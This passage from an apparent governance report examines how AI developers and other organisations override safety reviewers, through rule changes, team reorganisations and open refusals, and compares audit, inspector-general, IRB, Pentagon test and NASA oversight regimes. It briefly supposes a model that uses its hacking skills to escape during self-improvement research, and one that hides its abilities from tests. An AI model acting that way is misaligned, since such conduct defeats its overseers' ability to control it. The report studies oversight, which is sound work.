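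The public knows about the testers' concern because OpenAI disclosed it after millions of people had seen the flaw. If the update had been only slightly worse than the old model, the company would have had little reason to explain its decision. Outsiders can't tell how many other launches went ahead after a similar warning.

### Changing the rule

A company can also amend the rule that an objection relies on. If it does this before a dispute arises, reviewers will have no rule to invoke. An amendment can be legitimate, though, because safety frameworks are new and some early commitments were probably mistakes.

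Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company adopted a new version without this unconditional promise. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if its leaders think both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

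Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. On this argument, if one careful company pauses, less careful ones take the lead and the world is no safer. The new policy removed the firmest limit on Anthropic's own conduct, but it allowed more scrutiny by adding regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of planned safety measures.

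Kaplan's argument is serious, but it applies most strongly in a close race, which is when a company most needs a commitment to stop. Under the new wording, a reviewer who wants a pause must show both that the risk is significant and that Anthropic is in the lead. The second condition is unrelated to the model's safety, and the company's leaders judge whether it is met.

OpenAI's framework has its own exception for competition, which lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival's less careful release. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, limiting how much its own safeguards could achieve. It also promises to share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

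OpenAI must announce any such change, which makes the clause more visible than most overrides. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the SAG judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A reviewer might accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already available, and regard this as an ordinary judgement about risk instead of a change to the requirements. It is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to announce anything.

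The SAG cannot block changes to the framework. It reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, as with its other recommendations. Unless the board intervenes, a chief executive who expects an objection can therefore change the rule it would be based on, which removes the reviewers' strongest grounds for refusal.

Written commitments only partly predict what companies do. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic, once well known for its promise to pause, did not. According to Axios, Anthropic cited the quality of its safeguards rather than its competitors' behaviour, so it might have made the same decision before its pause policy was revised. The revision could matter more in a later decision if the safeguards are clearly inadequate.

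Amending the policy leaves a better record than the other quiet ways to override an objection. Anyone can compare two published versions of a policy and ask the company to explain the difference. But outsiders usually can't see whether a reviewer had objected to a particular model just before the rule changed.

### Changing the reviewers

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July as part of a wider restructuring (as cited in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks.

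OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web and the Indian news site ETV Bharat. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat changed the headline of *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) to reflect the denial.

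Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that neither side disputes the arrangement the *Financial Times* described, in which senior staff in existing teams take responsibility for separate subjects. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to lead the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

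The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a team and partly practical. Constantin argues that after the change no single team had an overall view. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. But Jain runs all of the company's safety work, whereas Scandinaro's team had focused on the gravest risks. Specialists who work alongside product and research staff may understand a model better and hear about problems sooner. But they may find it harder to raise a danger that falls between two specialties, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to escape during research on self-improvement.

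There is no public evidence that the Preparedness team had objected to a release, or that OpenAI reorganised the team to get round an objection. The timing invites suspicion, because the reorganisation came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in and shortly before OpenAI said that Astra might have Critical capabilities. But within two months, Jain was explaining why OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which would be odd if the company had just deprived its safety staff of influence.

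A longer pattern is more concerning. Adnkronos lists three earlier groups that OpenAI dissolved: Superalignment, which studied how to control very capable AI; AGI Readiness, which studied how to prepare for it; and Mission Alignment. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified in Musk v. Altman that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. Several safety leaders also left in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor.

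Even an innocent reorganisation can weaken a review. New reviewers need time to learn which concerns their predecessors raised and which promises managers made in reply. A persistent objection can disappear because the person who kept raising it now has a different job. This method, too, exploits the question of who can override the reviewer, since someone who can appoint and reassign reviewers doesn't need a formal power to overrule them. (Dismissing a reviewer in retaliation is a harsher version of the same thing.)

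Most records of a reorganisation, such as job titles and reporting lines, are internal. OpenAI did not publicly name the executive in charge of this work until reporters asked. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to document the decisions of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but not to announce changes to the teams that supply the group's evidence.

### Refusing openly

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, is the clearest example of a company openly refusing its review body's advice. In 2018 it created an AI ethics board of outside experts in policing, technology and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice, as it did in 2019 when the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras.

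In the spring of 2022, Axon asked the board about a limited pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8–4 against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Although members of the board had pleaded with the company to hold back, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much more ambitious plan on 2 June to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings.

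Nine members resigned and, in a joint statement, accused Axon of trading on the tragedy and objected to the surveillance the plan would require. By 6 June, four days after the announcement, Axon had suspended the project.

Smith said that Axon had meant the announcement to start a conversation, and that its passion for stopping mass shootings had led it to share its ideas quickly. He also regretted that some board members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. His explanation is partly persuasive, since Axon had announced a plan and not a finished product. But the board had already considered a narrower version and advised against it. If Axon wanted more discussion, it could have gone back to the board before announcing the plan.

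Axon broke no rule, because the final decision belonged to its chief executive. Board members could then only resign in public, which may have worked better than their vote. It is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the suspension, because the plan also drew heavy criticism from elsewhere. The resignations also meant that the people most willing to oppose Axon no longer had a role in reviewing its next idea. Axon had only suspended the project, so it remained free to return to it.

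Employees would find it harder to resign in protest. Axon's advisers had careers elsewhere, and the company had published their names and some of their work. A member of an AI developer's safety team who resigns may lose a salary and shares. They may also be unable to discuss confidential test results, so the public would often learn only that someone had left.

### Which overrides outsiders can see

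The six methods differ greatly in how visible they are to outsiders. The table's third column gives the question from the start of the report that each method exploits.

| Method | Best-documented case | Question exploited | Company's answer | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going around the review | GPT-4 test in India, 2022; GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | What happens to someone who ignores the reviewers (India); what triggers review (Turbo) | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it; Altman rejects claims of dishonesty | Almost nothing until insiders talk or a court hears evidence |
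| Leaving too little time | GPT-4o launch, 2024 | What the default is | OpenAI said it did not cut corners | The test results, but not the time allowed |
| Letting other evidence outweigh the objection | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Who makes the final decision | OpenAI called it the wrong call and changed its launch rules | The flaw, if it is obvious; the objection, if the company discloses it |
| Changing the rule | Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026; OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Who can override | Strict limits on one company achieve little if rivals ignore them | The old and new wording, but not any dispute behind the change |
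| Changing the reviewers | OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2026 | Who can override | OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team | Departures and leaked accounts of a reorganisation |
| Refusing openly | Axon's Taser drone, 2022 | Who makes the final decision | Axon said it wanted to start a conversation, then suspended the project | The decision and the objection, if the reviewers can speak |

Outsiders can check a company's conduct most easily against commitments it has published. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make its case without a source inside OpenAI by comparing what the company had promised with what it had published.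 Outsiders could not have made the same comparison for the test in India, because Microsoft and OpenAI had not published the joint board's decisions.

The known cases are a poor guide to which methods companies use most, because an open refusal becomes news, while a release that skips review and causes no harm may never come to light. The known cases of companies bypassing review date from 2022 and 2023, and much of the evidence emerged years later, so the public might not yet know about any similar cases in 2026.

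Suppose Alder's developer requires the chief executive to publish written reasons for overruling the head of safety, but leaves everything else as it was under Rule A. Overruling the head of safety would become more embarrassing, but classing Alder as a minor update or bringing its launch forward would not. A chief executive who wanted to avoid a dispute would have more reason to do one of these instead. The developer could prevent this by also recording every decision to exempt a model from review, how much time testers asked for and how much they received, and any change to the rules or the reviewers while a release was pending.

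## Internal auditors and inspectors general

A record of exempted models and shortened tests is only useful if someone outside the project reads it. In a company, this is a natural job for internal audit, and in a US federal agency it falls to the inspector general. Both offices can examine almost anything in the organisation and report their findings above the people they examine, to the board or to Congress. Neither can normally order a system to stop, because someone who approves or blocks a release cannot later judge that decision impartially.

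### Reporting to the board without taking decisions

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set out how auditors stay independent of the managers they examine. The head of internal audit (the chief audit executive) answers to the board, which authorises their appointment and removal. The two should meet at least once a year without managers present. The chief audit executive often reports to the chief executive for everyday administration, which leaves some room for pressure. The standards therefore list warning signs, such as managers withholding records, cutting the audit budget or pressing auditors to change a finding. The chief audit executive must tell the board about any such interference.

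The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal Audit Charter*, a template for organisations to adapt, gives auditors unrestricted access to the records, property and staff they need for their work. It also bars them from having operational authority over the activities they review, installing controls, or giving orders to employees outside their own team. At Alder's developer, an internal auditor could read the testers' report on the flaw and question everyone involved, but could not tell an engineer to hold back the model. If the auditor held the digital key to the release program, someone else would have to audit how the auditor used the key.

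Auditors do have a duty to escalate. If the chief audit executive concludes that managers have accepted more risk than the organisation's limits allow, the executive first raises this with the manager responsible, then with senior management, and must take it to the board if they do not resolve it. The board then decides what to do. Under the standards, the chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk.

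This rule has two weaknesses as a way to delay or stop a release. It sets no deadline and doesn't pause the release while the board considers the matter, so Alder could launch in the meantime. It also holds managers to the organisation's own limits, which may be vague. An auditor applying OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, would have no fixed number to cite, but would have a stronger case if the chief executive had skipped a required step.

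Escalation is most useful when the board has strong powers but lacks information. For example, a chief audit executive who reported to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could tell it about a dispute that executives had left out of their briefing. The standards also suggest recording management's reasons for accepting a risk and who accepted it, which would make it harder for that person to deny responsibility later.

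### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett makes the fullest argument for such an office in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Safety frameworks commit developers to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but Schuett argues that a pause is extremely expensive, which gives the people involved strong reasons to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. They may follow only the letter of the framework. An internal auditor could check for this by sitting in on their meetings, interviewing them and reading their documents.

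Auditors could also examine a developer's tests of its models. Developers may fail to test for some capabilities, and laboratory results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use. The people who test a model during training often also built it, and they may play down a worrying result. An auditor could challenge their interpretation before it reached the board.

Schuett distinguishes internal audit from the work of a chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report. OpenAI's directors lacked this second source in 2023. Schuett does not claim that an audit office would have changed the outcome of their dispute with Altman, but one might have told them about Microsoft's test in India.

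The third proposed benefit is a trusted contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a research lead is ignoring signs of danger could go to an auditor who doesn't work for that lead. Confidential information would stay inside the company, and the auditor could take the case to the board. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

There are three stated limits:

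- Audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. If the board had then asked for new assessments, the release could have slipped by further weeks or months.
- Senior managers can capture the office informally, whatever its reporting line, so companies also need outside auditors.
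- The benefits depend on individuals, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI.

Schuett thinks the possible delay is often worth accepting. Such a delay is also the clearest example of how an auditor without the power to refuse a release could still hold one up, by showing the board that it cannot rely on the evidence for going ahead.

Evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But this link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and methods for catching fraud are better established than methods for checking whether a model can hide its abilities.

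### How such an office could work

Schuett leaves the practical design to others. Gomez and colleagues address it, starting with what the auditors should examine. They divide the work into three levels, and the table adds an example from Alder's developer.

| Level of audit | What it examines | How quickly findings go out of date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and safeguards block them | Quickly, as attackers find new methods | Does Alder's safety filter stop known attacks? |
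| System | Security, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Does the shutdown command work on every copy? |
| Governance | Who decides, who can override them and whether they follow the rules | Slowest | Did anyone approve a release without the required review? |

Governance audits cost the least and most directly address whether a refusal has any effect, but they can lose touch with the technical facts. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident procedures, yet it left known flaws unrepaired and suffered a huge data breach in 2017. An audit based only on the documents could have missed those flaws. Gomez and colleagues conclude that governance audits need support from audits at the other two levels.

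OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026. A system audit that tried to use the stop might have found the fault beforehand, and a governance audit might have found that staff did not know when to step in themselves.

The next choice is what auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies carry little security risk, but show only what a company intends to do. Written procedures show how it plans to do it, and interviews and incident records show what staff do in practice. Model weights and system logs give direct evidence of how the technology behaves, but theft of the weights could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised rooms, time limits and tiers of access instead of simply granting or refusing access. OpenAI has done something similar, giving Apollo Research, an outside testing group, limited access to two models' internal reasoning. If auditors cannot see enough,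 they should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own staff know the systems and keep confidential information within the company, but outsiders may doubt that they judge their employer impartially. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less about the technology and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit office in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

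Frequency is the hardest problem in relying on audits to stop a dangerous release. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. AI developers were releasing major models roughly every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues published their paper, so an annual audit of a model's safeguards could describe a model that the company had already replaced. More frequent audits take up more of the time of the safety staff whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits for governance, extra audits after serious incidents, and automated checks for systems that change quickly.

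They also describe rapid reviews for unexpected problems, including deployments that went ahead without the required safety approval. These reviews take six to eight weeks. Alder's testers found their flaw ten days before launch, so even a rapid review would finish more than a month too late. It would be most useful for establishing how the release happened and preventing a repeat with the next model.

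### What the EU asks for, and who has such an office

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring signatories to have an internal audit office. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, requires them to make someone responsible for assurance, which means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's ways of assessing and reducing systemic risk are adequate.

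However, the code lists internal assurance providers, such as an audit office, only "if available". It also describes a more demanding arrangement that companies can adopt if they want the Commission to presume they have met the requirement. Under this arrangement, the responsible person might be a chief audit executive, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent" and by outside assurance as appropriate. A company can therefore comply without creating an audit office, though it may have to explain why its alternative is good enough. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

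No leading AI developer is clearly known to have an internal audit office that covers the safety of its models. Schuett found none in public information, but noted that companies might have one that was undisclosed or went by another name. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared what eight developers had published by November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI provided for security audits, with Anthropic's auditors reporting to management. Google DeepMind mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard. Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention auditing, and the three Chinese companies in the comparison had no public safety framework.

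This comparison covers documents, not everything the companies do, and is now a year old. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists a new compliance framework from December 2025 and a revised Responsible Scaling Policy from February 2026. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind) and Meta also have internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do. It is unclear whether those auditors review decisions to release AI models or mostly cover finance and ordinary business controls. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, so an AI developer that lists there will need one, but the exchange does not require that function to examine model safety.

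### What the law gives US inspectors general

The powers of inspectors general are more secure than those of corporate auditors, because Congress created them and an agency cannot repeal them. The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles inspectors general to all records available to their agency that relate to its programmes. They can also subpoena documents held by people and companies outside the government. An inspector general investigating how a contractor tested an AI system could demand the test results, even if the agency had never asked for them. Most inspectors general cannot compel testimony from people who don't work for the government.

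Agencies have sometimes resisted giving inspectors general access to records. In 2015 lawyers at the Department of Justice concluded that the department could withhold certain sensitive records from its own inspector general, including some from wiretaps and grand juries. Congress responded in 2016 by strengthening the right of access. A company's internal auditors would have had to rely on their board to get such records.

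The head of an agency supervises its inspector general but generally may not prevent an audit or investigation. The heads of some departments may do so, mainly to protect national security and ongoing criminal cases, but the department must then inform Congress. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year and list the recommendations that their agency has not carried out.

Inspectors general who find a particularly serious or flagrant problem report it immediately to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within seven days, with any comments. These reports, known as "seven-day letters", are rare. In 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency sent one because the agency's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, was refusing to cooperate fully with investigators. The letter informed Congress of the dispute but could not force Jackson to answer.

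The seven-day letter is faster than any reporting procedure in the auditors' standards. If Alder belonged to a federal agency, Congress could learn of the flaw before the launch date. But the agency could still launch on time, because the letter does not suspend the activity it describes.

The Act also forbids an agency to give its inspector general responsibility for operating programmes, for much the same reason that corporate auditors stay out of management. If the agency rejects a recommendation to switch off an AI system, Congress can hold a hearing, cut funding or change the law, but each of these takes time and requires enough interested lawmakers.

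### Three reviews of technology already in use

Cities also have inspectors general, under their own laws. In March 2019 the inspector general for the Los Angeles Police Department reviewed LASER, a programme that used data to pick out places and people for extra police attention. The review found that officers had inconsistently applied the criteria for scoring people as "chronic offenders", and that 44 per cent of the people flagged had no more than one arrest for a violent crime. Poor records also made it hard to tell whether the programme reduced crime.

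The police chief, Michel Moore, ended LASER the following month. The inspector general's review probably helped, since it gave him and the civilian police commission evidence from inside the system. But local campaigners had been attacking the programme for years, and the department had already suspended the list of chronic offenders in August 2018. The review also raised doubts about PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen. The department kept using PredPol for another year, until April 2020, when Moore ended it, citing the cost. The chief made the decision in both cases.

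Chicago's inspector general had less immediate effect. In August 2021 the office reported on ShotSpotter, which uses a network of microphones, software and human reviewers to alert police to gunfire. Police had found evidence of a gun crime in only 9.1 per cent of about 50,000 alerts that the company had classed as probable gunshots. The other alerts were not necessarily false, because a shooter can leave with the evidence before police arrive. But the finding undermined the claim that the system regularly led officers to crimes they could investigate.

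The city had already extended its ShotSpotter contract before the report came out, and it extended the contract again in 2022. Supporters argued that faster alerts helped officers reach wounded people. Brandon Johnson promised to drop ShotSpotter while running for mayor, won the election in 2023 and announced the end of the contract in February 2024. The inspector general had supplied evidence for the political debate, but the election decided the outcome. The service ran until September 2024, three years after the report.

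More recently, in January 2026, the inspector general of the federal Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had approved two generative AI chat tools for use with patients' information but had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks to patients. The officials responsible for the tools had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre. A chat tool that leaves a drug out of a summary could contribute to a wrong treatment, so the lack of a formal process matters even if no patient has yet been harmed.

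The inspector general published this warning before finishing the review, which suggests that the office knew how long a full report would take. Publishing early is probably the best way for an inspector general to respond to a fast-moving deployment. But doctors and nurses had already started using the tools when the warning came out, and the decision whether to suspend them still belonged to the department.

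### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those of the Departments of Defense, State and Veterans Affairs. The emails cited "changing priorities". The law allows a president to remove an inspector general, but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed reason specific to the case. Trump met neither condition. Congress had added the requirement for a detailed reason in 2022, after earlier dismissals.

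Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were illegal. But she declined to reinstate the officials, because the president could give the required notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later.

The ruling shows that the notice rule cannot keep an inspector general in office if the president is determined to remove them. The rule can give Congress a month to object, and it creates a public record of the reasons for the removal.

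The effect of the dismissals on the reviews is harder to judge. An inspector general who has seen colleagues lose their jobs overnight may hesitate to criticise something the president favours, and outsiders would not know if that hesitation had stopped a report from being written. But the offices kept their staff and legal powers. The new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been an adviser to the department's secretary, which raised doubts about her independence, yet her office issued the warning about chat tools.

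### A federal rule that does require a stop

The strongest instruction for US agencies to stop using risky AI systems comes from the White House budget office, not from inspectors general. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It does not cover national security systems. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, a written assessment of its effects, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements.

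This default resembles Alder's Rule B, whereas an inspector general's recommendation leaves the system in use until somebody in charge acts on it.

But each agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The first ground is sensible, because an agency should not have to switch off a working safety system over missing paperwork. The second is much broader, and an agency that depends on a system can nearly always describe losing it as an obstacle.

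The officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system, and the memorandum makes that officer responsible for promoting AI there. Agencies can also exempt small, temporary pilot projects if the same officer certifies them.

As a check on waivers, chief AI officers must track them, report them to the budget office and publish a summary with reasons. Extensions can also postpone a stop. An earlier memorandum, from March 2024, set similar requirements with a deadline of December that year. By the deadline, agencies had reported more than 200 uses of AI that could affect rights or safety, and the budget office had given most of them up to another year to comply. Many of those delays may have been reasonable for systems already in daily use, but they kept the systems running without all the required safeguards. The budget office replaced the memorandum before the extra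 year was over.

An inspector general can demand the evidence behind a waiver, check whether the claimed obstacle was real and tell Congress if it was not, but can't cancel the waiver. A chief AI officer who expects that audit still has a reason to refuse the weaker waiver requests.

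## Fields in which an internal refusal binds

A federal agency's chief AI officer can waive the rules that would otherwise stop a risky system, but no one else at a hospital, including its director, may approve a risky experiment on patients that the review board has not approved. Rules in weapons testing, spaceflight and data protection also shield some internal reviewers from the people running a project, but those reviewers are easier to override.

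### Review boards for research on people

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews studies on human subjects, such as drug trials, before they begin. In the United States, the main federal rules apply to research that a federal department conducts or supports. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives a board the power to approve a study, require changes or reject it.

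Section 46.112 of the rules makes this power a veto. Hospital or university officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one "if it has not been approved by an IRB". They therefore cannot approve a study that the board has refused or has not finished reviewing. A tied vote also blocks a study, because approval requires a majority of the members present. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by institution* applies the same rule to research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whoever pays for it.

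The board needs at least five members, one of whom has no other tie to the institution. Nobody with a conflicting interest in a study may help review it. If the board rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. One experienced member can approve a low-risk study alone but cannot reject it. This saves time and prevents one cautious reviewer from blocking a study without persuading colleagues.

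The board's power continues after the study begins. Researchers must report any proposed change and wait for approval, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard. A researcher who avoided review by calling a change minor, as the head of product could under Alder's Rule A, would be breaking federal rules. Under section 46.113 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, the board can also suspend a study that departs from the board's requirements or has been associated with unexpected serious harm. The board must promptly report the suspension to the head of the federal agency concerned, so the institution cannot easily hide it.

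Institutions obey their review boards because they promise the government in writing to follow the rules for research on people, and their federal research money depends on it. In June 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The following month the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. A director who ignores a review board therefore puts the institution's other studies at risk too. However, the university's board had approved Roche's study, and a board's veto can prevent harm only if its reviewers recognise the danger.

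It is unclear how well institutional review boards protect people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that neither federal overseer had assessed this. It counted about 2,300 boards in the US. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. Oversight has probably weakened since then. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that the Office for Human Research Protections had about 10 staff, down from about 40 at full strength.

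Researchers can also choose a more lenient board. Independent boards, which are not part of the institutions doing the research, handled 25 per cent of reviews of certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021, according to GAO. They charge for their reviews, so a board that often refuses may lose business. In 2009 undercover GAO investigators made up a surgical gel and sent three independent boards a plan to test it on patients. Two boards rejected the plan and the third approved it.

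The biggest limitation for AI is that the boards weigh the risks to the people in the study but, under the rules, are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A board reviewing an experiment in which volunteers used Alder to plan laboratory work would consider whether the volunteers were safe, but not whether the results could help somebody build a biological weapon.

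### The Pentagon's test director

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Lawmakers worried that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately or giving Congress the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The president appoints the director, who works inside the Department of Defense but outside the services that buy the weapons.

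The director can veto the department's plan for testing a weapon. A major programme cannot begin operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, until the director has approved the test plan. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, meaning the early batches, until that testing is complete. The department must also wait for the director's report before making a final decision on full production. The U.S. Code (2019) requires the report to go to both the secretary of defence and the defence committees of Congress. The committees must get the same version as the secretary, who may attach comments.

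The director cannot forbid production, however. If the report concludes that a weapon does not work, the secretary can still order thousands of them. The law guarantees independent testing and that Congress hears the results first, which is more than OpenAI's framework guarantees its board before a disputed release. A secretary who goes ahead after a bad report has to defend the decision to Congress, which controls the budget.

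The department can also put a weapon into operational use before the report is due, in which case the director has to submit a report on what is known. Early batches can also be very large. Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters when the aircraft was approved for full production in March 2024. A similar rule for AI models would do little if it covered only the "full" public release and let a company first offer the model to a hundred million people as a preview.

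In May 2025 the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, cut the director's staff without changing any of these powers. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found redundant functions not required by law. The order limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office previously had 94 people.

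Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called them "dangerous". The law still requires a report on every major programme, so with half the staff the office will have to examine some programmes less closely, although some of the work may well have been redundant. The director could refuse to approve test plans that the office has no time to study, but would then be blamed for every delayed programme. The dispute continued into August 2026, when the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter about a GAO review of the test office.

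### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's technical authority

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. The worst leak so far had come on the coldest launch, when the seals were at about 12°C. Given the forecast, the seals would be below freezing for Challenger's launch.

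NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the company's advice without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

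Lund told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the usual burden of proof had changed during the call. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it felt it had to prove that they would fail. The engineers couldn't do that, because nobody had flown the boosters in such cold. Under the usual burden of proof, the same lack of evidence would have been a reason to wait.

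The commission also found that the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the engineers' objection. The O-rings had been under a formal launch constraint since 1985, which should have kept the shuttle on the ground until somebody resolved the problem. The NASA manager in charge of the boosters, who was also responsible for having them ready on time, had imposed the constraint and then waived it for flight after flight.

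NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing another seven people.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would control the technical standards and be the only body that could grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, so managers would have to request waivers from people who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

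NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer before shuttle flights resumed in July 2005. From 2006 it replaced this with a broader system covering engineering, safety and health across the agency. The technical authorities are funded separately from the projects they check, and they rule on waivers from technical requirements. If a risk to human life remains, the authorities must agree that it is acceptable, the project manager must accept it, and the people exposed to it, usually the astronauts, must consent.

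The technical authorities can still be overruled under the new system. If they disagree with a project manager, the dispute goes up two parallel chains of command and can end with NASA's administrator. The manager may continue "at risk" in the meantime, after telling the next level up.

In June 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, used this power to overrule the chief engineer and the head of safety, who had both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because its fuel tank could still shed dangerous foam. Griffin had a schedule to meet, since NASA had to finish building the International Space Station before the shuttles' planned retirement in 2010. The two officials accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

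One safe flight does not show that Griffin was right. But the process was much better than in 1986, because the person who made the decision had heard the objection and publicly took responsibility for rejecting it. The board's recommendation would have given the reviewers more power than this process did.

### Data protection officers

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. No reviewer at an AI developer is known to have comparable legal protection.

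Despite this protection, an employer can remove an officer for other reasons, such as a reorganisation. German law is stricter and requires a serious cause. The EU's Court of Justice allowed that rule in 2022, in the case of an officer whom the company Leistritz had dismissed while outsourcing her work.

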